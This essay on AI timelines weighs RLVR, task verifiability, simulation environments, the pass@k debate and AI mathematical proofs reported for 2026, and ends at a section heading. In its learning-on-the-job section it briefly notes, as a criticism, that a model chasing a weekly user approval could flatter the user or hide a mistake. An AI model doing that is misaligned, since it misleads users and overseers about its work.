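In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By then, he expects an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The update calls METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when an automated coder will arrive. It also mentions rapidly growing sales of coding agents and the predictions of researchers inside AI companies.

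Changing one assumption can shift such forecasts a great deal. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the AI Futures Project's model has 33 parameters. Changing just one of them, which controls whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

The trend also doesn't show what caused the progress. RLVR became prominent at about the time the doubling sped up, but models were also gaining from more computing power and better tools. Forecasters can extrapolate the trend without attributing it to RLVR, but if RLVR explains all of the progress, the trend might not apply to work that is hard to check.

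Other critics of the normal-technology view make entirely different arguments. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from May 2026, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about slow diffusion but argues that this is irrelevant. It mainly objects to the comparison with electricity, on the grounds that earlier technologies assisted human thought while AI emulates it.

Ryan Greenblatt's forecast relies much more directly on checkable tasks. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE [software engineering] tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026), he roughly doubled his probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, to a little under 30%. One reason was that models were completing software projects that would take a person months or years, as long as success was easy to check and the work needed few new ideas. He spent an hour or two writing instructions,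 then set AI agents to work on two very large projects of this kind. He judged that they did 3 to 12 months of useful work, though the code was low quality.

Greenblatt thinks AI does better on large, easily verified software projects because the developer can train the model on such tasks, and because the model can write its own tests as it works and use them to keep correcting its mistakes. He estimated that the 50% time horizon on these projects was about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. A commenter replying to *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* on the Alignment Forum suggested another explanation, that these projects are easy to divide and delegate. If that accounts for most of the success, more RLVR may help less with work that is hard to divide.

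Greenblatt's evidence is good support for the claim that AI systems are highly capable at checkable tasks, but much weaker support for the claim that this capability transfers to other tasks. He found that taste and judgement were improving substantially more slowly than general agentic skill, and that taste did not transfer well between fields. He also wrote that machine-learning research at AI companies typically needs either expensive evaluation or a fair amount of taste and judgement. He would therefore expect very high performance on cheaply checked tasks alone to speed up AI research only moderately before something else became the bottleneck.

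### Teenage drivers and data efficiency

The forecasters' most direct answer to the need for field experience is that future AI will need less of it. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and that some are passable after ten or twenty hours. It argues that self-driving cars probably took two decades because AI learns much less from each example than a person does. On this view, Narayanan and Kapoor's feedback loops take decades only if future AI never becomes more data-efficient than current AI, or at least never more data-efficient than people. The forecasters see no reason to assume that, and they expect data efficiency to improve, as other skills do, with computing power, better algorithms and AI's own contributions to research.

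This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the history of self-driving cars sets a fixed timetable. But the teenager's ten or twenty hours are on real roads, so the example shows that a learner may need very little field experience, not that it needs none. The teenager has also spent some sixteen years seeing, moving and watching traffic. A reader of the essay who has taught motorcycling added that beginners correctly steer left to lean into a right turn without being taught, and usually without noticing. The reader suspects that people reuse inborn circuits for such skills. If so, part of the human advantage comes from evolution, and an AI developer would have to find a substitute for it.

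Greater efficiency also shortens some delays more than others. The fleet of 100 cars makes a certain dangerous mistake about once every 50 days, so a system that needed one example instead of ten would learn to avoid it in about 50 days instead of more than a year. It could avoid the wait entirely only if it foresaw the mistake from what it already knew, as a careful driver sometimes can. Its makers would still need about 3 million miles without the mistake to be 95% confident that it now happened less than once in a million miles. That would take this fleet another 150 days, although this wait delays trust and adoption more than it limits the car's ability.

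The AI Futures Project also asks how data-efficient ChatGPT would have to become to learn useful social knowledge from its few hundred million conversations a day. It may not have to become very efficient, but those conversations exist only because ChatGPT is already widely used, so the argument is for learning quickly through deployment. It counts against the claim that such learning must take decades, but it does not support the claim that a laboratory can do without users. Conversations also often end before anyone knows the outcome. For example, a manager may ask how to handle a dispute between two employees and never report whether the advice worked.

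### A better learner, built in a data centre

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) develops the data-efficiency reply further. It accepts that current methods would need millions of examples for each job, and that collecting them could take years or decades. But it predicts that AI companies will first automate AI research, then use the automated researchers to invent a learning algorithm that needs no more examples than a person does. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that Forethought's Tom Davidson expects this to happen quickly, partly because people show that such learning is possible.

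Forethought argues that a training method developed on simulated tasks could work on real ones, even if a network trained on those simulated tasks would not. The AlphaZero method can learn either chess or Go, although a network trained on chess is poor at Go. Similarly, human learning evolved for hunting on the savannah but also works for string theory. Companies could also test for transfer by developing a method on mathematics and code and then trying it on accounting software, government computer systems and a few real-world tasks.

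The distinction is sound, and it answers part of Reed's objection that researchers in an isolated laboratory cannot tell whether practice is improving the real skill. The examples are less reassuring. Chess and Go have complete rules, so AlphaZero's success at them is weak evidence about work that lacks such rules. Evolution shaped human learning in the physical and social world, and people later applied it to symbols, whereas the laboratory's method would have to start with symbols and extend to that world. Tests on different kinds of software are useful, but they share convenient features such as quick results and the chance to start again.

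Even with the new algorithm, Forethought expects companies to collect data on each job after the explosion in AI research. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore head-mounted cameras, an AI system would have about 300 years of experience within four months. Covering 1,000 jobs this way would take a million people. At the $100 an hour in *AI 2027*, their time would cost about $67 billion, though people recorded at their usual work might accept much less. For skills specific to one role, the AI would have to shadow the person in that role.

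Forethought suggests that employers who refuse to share their data could be offered AI that is trained on it and works only for them, but admits that distrust, employee resistance or the law could prevent such deals. It guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. That is far faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but it still includes a stage in which AI learns from real-world work.

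The plan also depends on automating AI research before the better learning algorithm exists. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that much of what people call algorithmic progress in AI has come from better data. It names RLVR as the main exception, while noting that RLVR also depends on its datasets. Forethought considers this quite plausible, and accepts that abilities gained through reinforcement learning still generalise only to a fairly limited extent. If that continues, companies may have to record their researchers' screens or build environments for most parts of AI research, which Forethought thinks could significantly delay the automation of that research.

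## A middle position that some tasks can be checked but not practised at scale

Some writers on AI have concluded that this kind of training needs both a verifier and a way for the model to practise repeatedly. A sales manager can easily count the orders that a campaign brought in, but nobody can run the same campaign a thousand times from the same starting point. These writers' position is somewhere between that of the forecasters and that of Narayanan and Kapoor.

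### What makes a task easy to train on

The AI researcher Jason Wei made the best-known case for the importance of verifiers in his 2025 *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Wei pointed out that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can quickly check a finished one. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Still others are far harder to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Preparation sometimes makes checking easier. For example, an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to mark.

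Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier it is to check a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He names five properties that make the difference:

- Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many checks can run at the same time.
- The result of the check closely tracks the quality of the solution.
- The check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them.

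Wei expects that within a few years AI will solve any solvable problem that has all five properties. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of a fixed size, which Google's AlphaEvolve worked on by guessing and checking on a large scale.

Wei's five properties all describe the check, and none covers how long an attempt takes, what it costs or whether the model can start again. These omissions don't matter for the hexagon problem, where an attempt is only a proposed arrangement. Wei does say that speed of iteration is critical and explains why progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one. But he left it off the list, and he treats being able to verify solutions as equivalent to being able to create an environment.

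Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a shorter list in *Verifiability*, a November 2025 post. He says an environment must be resettable, so the model can start a new attempt; efficient, so it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so an automatic process can score each one. Only the last condition is about the verifier. Karpathy uses "verifiable" to cover all three, which is perhaps why people who repeat the idea often remember only the scoring.

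In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy also explained why he had lost trust in benchmarks. Almost every benchmark is a verifiable environment, so a developer can build training tasks that closely resemble it. A model's abilities then "spike" around what people test. Karpathy asked what it would look like for a model to beat every benchmark and still not be AGI.

### Computer use and grindability

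In a June 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that a task must be "grindable" as well as verifiable. A model must be able to attempt a grindable task many times in parallel, in a simulator that starts from the same state and responds the same way each time. This requirement roughly matches the first two of Karpathy's conditions.

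Patel, who has since come to expect faster progress, offered this to explain why AI had improved much more slowly at computer use, which means operating websites and applications as a person does, than at code. The gap puzzled him because computer use is easy to check. For example, a developer can check whether the right item has been ordered from Etsy. To train a model on code, a developer can copy a half-finished program into a thousand identical containers and have a thousand agents try to add the missing feature. A thousand agents can't practise the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. A developer could build a clone of the site, but at the time this took a great deal of labour.

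Identical starting points matter as well as the number of attempts. In a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Grant Sanderson, creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel pointed out that if two attempts begin from the same state and only one succeeds, the cause must be something the model did differently. GRPO relies on this when it compares attempts within a group. If one agent finds the watch in stock and another finds it sold out, the first may score higher without having done anything better.

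Models need so much practice because they learn inefficiently from data, a weakness that Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, places at the centre of current AI. He roughly estimates that models in training are a millionth as efficient as people. A learner as efficient as a person would have much less need for tasks that can be practised at scale, so this position would be undermined if Forethought's prediction of a better learning algorithm came true.

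Patel calls his explanation a naive theory from someone outside the AI companies, and he names other possible causes. Pretraining data contains much less good visual material than text, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. Either could have slowed progress on computer use even if Amazon had welcomed the agents.

Computer use has also improved quickly. In August 2026, the top agent on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) scored 90.2% on OSWorld-Verified, a standard test of computer use. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported that its new model scored 72.6% on the harder OSWorld 2.0, with credit for partly finished tasks. Agents complete whole tasks less often. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% without it, on a modified version of the test.

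OpenAI used only the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that work without internet access. Somebody has already made these tasks repeatable, so fast progress on them fits Patel's theory quite well. That progress is weaker evidence about how an agent would do on live websites, which change and sometimes block agents.

### Sixty-four attempts at a program and at a sales campaign

If a model has probability p of succeeding at a task, its chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a success rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. GRPO would give a lone success among 64 attempts an advantage of about +7.9 and each failure about −0.13, so training would strongly reinforce whatever worked. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of any success in 64 attempts falls to 6%. About 94% of groups of 64 would have no successes and so teach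 the model nothing, and the model would need about 1,300 attempts for a 73% chance of at least one success.

For a coding task, the main limit on running 1,300 attempts is money. Suppose each attempt takes 40 minutes, about what GPT-6 Astra needs for an OSWorld 2.0 task, and costs $15.70, the figure Steel.dev lists for another agent on the same benchmark. With enough computers to run all the attempts at once, 64 attempts would cost about $1,000 and 1,300 would cost about $20,000, and both batches would take 40 minutes.

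Suppose the task is a three-month sales campaign. Running 64 campaigns one after another would take 16 years, and the product would probably no longer exist by the end. The company could run them all at once, but it would need 64 separate groups of customers. The groups would differ, and customers in one might hear about the offer made to another.

Luck is a further problem. Suppose each campaign contacts 100 people, and each person has a 5% chance of buying whatever the model does. The average campaign makes five sales, but there is about an 84% chance that at least one of the 64 makes ten or more. Training would then reward that campaign's methods, although they made no difference. The luck averages out over enough campaigns, but the company can't run that many. At three months a step, R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps would have taken 2,600 years, and a method that needed only a hundredth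 as many steps would still take 26 years.

A company could train a model on individual emails instead of whole campaigns. A large retailer sends millions of emails and finds out within days which ones customers answer, so the model could practise on a large scale. But an email can get replies without leading to sales, and a model trained on replies might learn to write emails that provoke people. How far the sales example generalises probably depends on how much of a long task can be split into parts that still serve its purpose.

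### Real work that cannot start again

Patel's other examples are building a business, winning court cases, trading profitably and helping a candidate win an election. Patel asks what environment could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson. Each of these tasks has to be attempted in the real world, may take months or years to produce a result, and cannot be rerun with one decision changed. Reinforcement learning researchers already recognise learning under these conditions as an open problem.

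Mathematics is at the other extreme. Sanderson described a program that would try endlessly to extend Mathlib, a library of mathematics written for the proof checker Lean. Lean can confirm every step, so people could leave the program running for ten years and then see what it had found. He thought no other field offered anything like this. Patel noted that Lean would confirm that the steps were correct, but not that the results were interesting.

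They discussed how long it can take to find that out, using the history of group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Joseph-Louis Lagrange suspected that symmetry was the right way to study whether fifth-degree equations have a general formula for their solutions. About fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no such formula exists. Évariste Galois then went further into the symmetries behind the problem, but his papers were rejected and he died young. By Sanderson's account, about twenty years passed before Joseph Liouville saw value in the notes, and about twenty more before Camille Jordan turned the ideas into something like the modern theory. Physicists used the theory to predict quarks in the twentieth century.

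A verifier that rewarded solving the problem would have rewarded Abel but probably not Galois, because Abel had already settled the main question. Human reviewers at the time didn't reward Galois's work either. Sanderson wondered whether a verifier could reward small, economical concepts, which might capture some of what Galois was after, though he didn't think this would be easy. He also said that people recognised the value of Einstein's general relativity right away, so important ideas do not always take a century to be recognised.

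Group theory and the sales campaign are hard to train on for different reasons. A model can propose a thousand new concepts in an afternoon, but it is hard to tell which are good. With the campaign, it is hard to make enough attempts to learn from.

| Task | Can a model cheaply repeat the attempt? | When is the result known? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a feature to a program | Yes | Within minutes |
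| Ordering from a shopping website | Only on a clone of the site | Within minutes |
| Running a three-month sales campaign | No | After three months |
| Proposing a new mathematical concept | Yes | Sometimes after decades |

### Whether simulation can make more work grindable

The forecasters' best reply is that AI will build the missing simulators. Patel largely accepts this for computer use. He expects great progress once coding agents can clone applications accurately, and notes that building the clones would also give the agents good practice at coding.

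Researchers at Microsoft Research and three American universities have already made some progress towards this. Their system, WildAWM, described in the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *「假电脑」教AI用电脑，出的题连GPT-6 Astra都做不对* (2026), creates a fictional person's whole personal computer, with websites, email, files and a history. A coding agent fills in the history day by day, and the researchers keep a day only if replaying it twice gives identical results. In one task, the model must help Jordan, who is about to run a half-marathon, choose a watch. It must rank the candidates in Jordan's notes, find the right one on an imitation Amazon by its appearance, put it in the cart, record the choice and tell a friend.

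The researchers trained two Qwen models only on these invented computers, and both improved on all eight outside benchmarks. On 100 randomly chosen attempts, the verifiers' verdicts matched those of much more expensive AI judges, which could inspect the computer directly, 95% of the time. This is good evidence that AI can make it possible to practise ordinary computer work at scale without access to real accounts.

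Good tasks were harder to produce than good computers. Only 341 of 2,551 drafts passed the researchers' checks. They rejected a task if their graders disagreed about any of at least six trial attempts, or if no attempt succeeded. These rules are sensible, but they select tasks with clear outcomes that existing models can sometimes achieve. For example, a verifier can check that the right watch is in the cart, but not whether Jordan was happy with it on race day.

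Normal-technology proponents can make this point more strongly about sales or politics, where the omitted reactions are most of the task. In *RL Researchers Need to Distinguish Between Solving Simulators and Using Simulators*, Vandergrift, Elelimy and White (2026) separate the aim of doing well in a simulator from the aim of using it as a stand-in for learning in deployment. The two aims are nearly the same for chess, but a model trained in a simulated election could learn to win over the simulated voters without learning what real voters want.

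Another difficulty is how many simulators a job would need. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a dinner at which a biologist described deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher answered that it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thought this missed the point, since people are valuable precisely because nobody has to build a training loop for each small part of their work. The forecasters can answer that such loops will become easy to build once AI does the building. WildAWM supports this for office software but offers much less evidence about slides, which somebody has to prepare from real tissue.

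Patel also considers a more speculative kind of simulation he calls dreaming, in which a model would build its own imitation of a situation it had met and practise there. He compares this to EfficientZero, a program that plays dozens of steps in its own simulation for every step it takes in a real Atari game. It would probably beat a human novice at an unfamiliar Atari game after each had played for two hours. He admits that the world is much harder to imitate than an Atari game. The dream would also have to start from something the model had seen.

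### Learning on the job

Patel proposes training models on their experience in deployment. By his estimate, AI companies use 30 to 50% of their computing to serve customers, and this does almost nothing to improve the models, even though it is where they work in real organisations and make real mistakes. Some products do learn from use. Cursor, a coding tool, trains a model to predict which of its suggested edits programmers will accept, but it has data from more than 400 million requests a day, all for the same skill.

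Patel suggests that models could learn different things from different users through a technique called on-policy self-distillation. Suppose a model has worked with an accountant for a week and picked up how the firm does things. That knowledge is in the record of the session, not in the model's parameters. Developers would train a copy without the record to match, token by token, the predictions of the model that has it. This needs no verifier and gives the copy far more guidance than a single score at the end. However, it can pass on only what the original model learned during the week, including anything it got wrong.

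He imagines that by the end of 2027 a user might work with an AI for a week and then give it a thumbs up or down, with approved sessions going back into training. RLVR would make models competent enough to start work, and most later improvement would come from doing it. On this view, Narayanan and Kapoor are right that models can't learn everything in a laboratory, but a model with millions of users might learn in weeks what the two expect to take decades.

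The weekly thumbs up is the weak part of the plan. It records whether the user was pleased at the end of the week, which is roughly what a reward model estimates, and a model could earn it by flattering the user or hiding a mistake. A law firm could give the AI a thumbs up every week for two years and then lose the case, and adding more users would not make the lawsuit finish sooner.

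## Whether the training creates new ability, and how far it has gone in mathematics

Patel's plan for learning on the job depends on RLVR first making a model competent enough to start work. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR teaches a model to solve problems that were beyond it or only helps it more reliably produce solutions it already found occasionally. If RLVR only adds reliability, the base model limits what practice in a laboratory can achieve, and the third step of the forecasters' argument, which requires large new abilities, becomes doubtful.

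### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

The usual test is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure also counts problems the model solves only rarely.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 1%. After training, the model solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B.

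| Attempts (k) | Base model on A | Base model on B | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 45% |
| 8 | 57% | 8% | 32% | 50% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 47% | 74% | 50% |
| 256 | nearly 100% | 92% | 96% | 50% |

With one attempt at each problem, the trained model does much better than the base model. The base model overtakes it at 18 attempts, and by 256 the trained model is behind by half the problems on the test. The trained model is still the better choice for a customer who wants one good answer, but a mathematician with a verifier and plenty of computing time might prefer the base model.

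Training can make a model lose its ability to solve problem B without ever penalising a correct solution. In a group of eight attempts at B, the base model fails all eight about 92% of the time, and such a group gives GRPO no learning signal. Meanwhile, training on problems like A keeps changing the same parameters, and the model may lose the rare approach that solved B.

In practice, researchers generate n attempts at a problem, count the c correct ones and calculate how often a random selection of k would include a success:

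pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. If one of four attempts succeeds, three of the six possible pairs contain no success, so pass@2 is 0.5.

### The case that RLVR only adds reliability

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the best-known case that RLVR does not extend what a model can do, in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared open models that other teams had trained with RLVR, mostly versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. On the hardest tests, each model made up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

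The trained models did better when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a test with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and kept another 821 for testing:

| Training steps | Practice problems, pass@1 | Practice problems, pass@256 | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 |
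|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After step 150, accuracy rose by another 16 points on the practice problems but by only 3 on the held-out problems, where pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. Each step used 128 problems, so by the end the model had practised each problem about 29 times. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from too much practice on too few problems, which a company with more tasks could avoid.

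On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, another trained model solved 20, only one of which its base model had not solved.

Yue and colleagues explain this by how a language model explores. AlphaZero could start from random play because a board position allows few moves. A language model chooses among a huge number of tokens at every step, so if it strays far from its usual output, it almost always writes nonsense and gets no reward. Training can therefore reward only what the model already tends to write. They found that making the trained model's choices more random recovered some of the lost problems, but not all.

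Small models can learn new things through distillation, in which they imitate another model's written solutions. The same researchers tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and it beat its base model at every k. But R1 acquired much of its own skill through reinforcement learning on a far larger base model, so the success of distillation doesn't show that reinforcement learning was unimportant.

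### Lucky guesses and longer training

One weakness of pass@k in mathematics is that a model can guess. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked at random would have a 64% chance of guessing correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts. A model that can rule out most of the numbers would do better.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, proposed counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by RLVR. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as it had in Yue and colleagues' study, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure for the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is the better evidence because the base model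 could not have memorised the answers to an exam held after its training data ended.

The advantage was small on two easier tests, because the base model soon found sound solutions too. There was no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

The researchers had too many solutions to read, so they used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge the reasoning in each one several times, and checked some of the hardest cases by hand. Yue and colleagues had also worried about guessing, and had read solutions to AIME problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. They found at least one sound solution to five of the six clear cases for the base model, and to four of six for the trained one. These counts are too small to settle much, and they come from a smaller model. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern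 in programming, where guessing is a poor explanation because a program can hardly pass a full set of tests by luck. However, Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on a newer programming test.

Wen and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that rewarding answers alone favours sound reasoning. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 30% of attempts, and that sound reasoning gives the right answer 90% of the time and unsound reasoning 20%. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41, and the standard deviation is about 0.49. In a large group, a sound attempt then has an average advantage of about +1.0 and an unsound one about −0.43, so GRPO makes sound reasoning more common. This only works if the model already reasons soundly about a problem in some attempts. Otherwise training has no sound reasoning to reinforce, which is what Yue and colleagues say.

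Another reply is that the experiments ended too soon. As Wen and colleagues describe it, *ProRL* (2025) suggests that earlier runs kept to a single subject and stopped before the models had explored enough. Longer training produced new patterns of reasoning, but the paper also reports a drop in pass@k.

### Moving the boundary with a teacher's help

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, targeted the problems that ordinary RLVR cannot learn from. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find those it solved rarely or never. They then picked ten hard but solvable problems and ten just out of reach, and showed the model a teacher's solutions to these twenty. Next they ran GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. They did this for three rounds, measuring the model again at the start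 of each.

Across five models and three mathematics tests, the new training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models failed to solve 538 test problems after 256 attempts. After the new training, the models solved 226 of these. They still failed on 350 problems in total, which means they no longer solved 38 that they had solved before.

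This is good evidence that training can extend what a small model can solve, but the improvement didn't come from reinforcement learning alone. The teacher supplied the missing ideas, and the main comparison does not include a model that saw the teacher's solutions without the reinforcement learning. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models, which DeepSeek had made by distilling R1, got 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt, although Wen and colleagues used the same model to judge solutions to that exam. Perhaps the test cut off its long answers, in which case some of the improvement could come from learning to finish within the limit.

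### Why the largest models may differ

Wen and colleagues note that most studies of RLVR stop at 32 billion parameters because of the cost. The training is also short by commercial standards. The 450-step run by Yue and colleagues used about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total and less than half a percent of Beam's. Increasing the attempts per problem from 8 to 32 helped a little at large k, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would eventually overtake the base model.

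A larger base model should also solve more problems at least occasionally, which gives RLVR more correct solutions to reinforce. Once training has made a rare method common, the model can combine it with others and may solve problems it previously couldn't. The experiments mostly gave the model a question and marked one written answer, whereas companies now train agents that run code, see what went wrong and try again. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that this kind of interaction might produce new abilities.

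On long tasks, the distinction between reliability and ability is less clear. If a proof needs 100 steps in a row and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 38,000 attempts, and it has less than a 1% chance of succeeding within 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99.9%, the model completes the proof about 90% of the time. It could already do every step, but it can now complete a proof that it almost never could before. Real proofs differ because a model can notice and repair its mistakes, but much of the forecasters' case requires only this kind of improvement.

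None of this proves that RLVR avoids narrowing the largest models. To test that, somebody would have to compare a leading company's model before and after its reinforcement learning, on the same problems and with many attempts.

### From olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics offers a different kind of evidence, because a model that solves an open problem cannot have copied a known solution. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls that models could barely solve problems from a high-school competition in 2024, and that by 2025 AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the hardest contest for school students. The olympiad required original solutions to unfamiliar problems, but the people who set the problems already knew how to solve them.

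In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square have four such pairs, and squashing the square into two equilateral triangles gives five. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that in 1946 Paul Erdős found an arrangement slightly better than a simple grid and claimed that nobody could do better. For eighty years nobody did. The model found an infinite family of arrangements whose advantage grows as a fixed power of n, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. The model reached a conclusion that most experts had thought was false, which goes beyond filling a gap they had overlooked.

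OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a much larger result on September 8. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow could break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's system proved that it can, for a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed only by a smooth outside force. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes of a million dollars each in 2000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the proof the most important by an AI model so far, by a significant margin.

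About 10,000 agents worked on it at once in a group where they could message each other, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They finished 88 hours after the first agents started, having written about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. People chose the problem and told different groups which answer to try to prove. When a smaller team of agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used a coding agent to pass useful ideas between groups.

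So the result came from a trained model combined with an enormous search. It bears on the dispute over pass@k because a model that training had stopped from producing rare ideas would be poorly suited to such a large search. The result suggests that any narrowing in the best models is tolerable, or that companies have found ways around it. It doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning added, because nobody has run the same search with the base model.

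Two more famous problems followed in the autumn. On October 6, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, again with a version in Lean. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it in an October 2026 post, *The Mathocalypse*. The result implies that for many problems of finding the best arrangement or schedule, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, so no efficient method can do it unless P = NP. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

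On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given value can stray from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written, and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers the next day.

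The Riemann proof relied more on one person than the Navier–Stokes proof did. Alpöge says that he steered the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026). The proof is therefore strong evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

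These results rule out reading Yue and colleagues as showing that RLVR is limited to what people have already written. Even if RLVR can only select from what a base model might write, the base model can combine parts of human text in ways that no author has tried, and some of those combinations turn out to be proofs of famous conjectures. Patel thinks much of the recent progress comes from models persistently connecting ideas from many fields. That casts doubt on Narayanan's claim that language models were nowhere near making such connections, even with the few exceptions he allowed.

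### How much credit RLVR deserves

The companies have disclosed little about how they trained the models behind these results. OpenAI described the model that solved the unit distance problem as a new general-purpose reasoning model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at that problem. OpenAI said it had begun training the Navier–Stokes model on August 28 and was still training it, and that the model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes announcement explains in some detail how the agents worked together but does not mention verifiers, reward or the kinds of task the model practised.

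This secrecy is common. Scientific American reports that Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its AlphaProof system had solved three difficult competition problems, but the methods didn't appear in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later. The mathematician Jim Portegies blamed commercial interest.

Crediting RLVR with these results is therefore partly an inference, though a reasonable one. OpenAI said that reinforcement learning produced o1's gains in mathematics, outside estimates suggest that a large and growing share of computing goes into this stage of training, and the most dramatic progress has come in mathematics, which has the best verifiers. But the newer models may also have had better pretraining, and the Navier–Stokes system had thousands of agents, a library and people directing it. RLVR was probably necessary for these results but far from sufficient.

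There is also some doubt about whether the Navier–Stokes result was free of user data. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge had used a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI denied the allegations circulating about the proof's origins. It says it began after hearing rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, and that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was released. It also says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. The two proofs differ considerably, so any such help was probably small. Still, a company with many expert customers may find it hard to show that a model improved without their data.

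### Proof and the rest of mathematics

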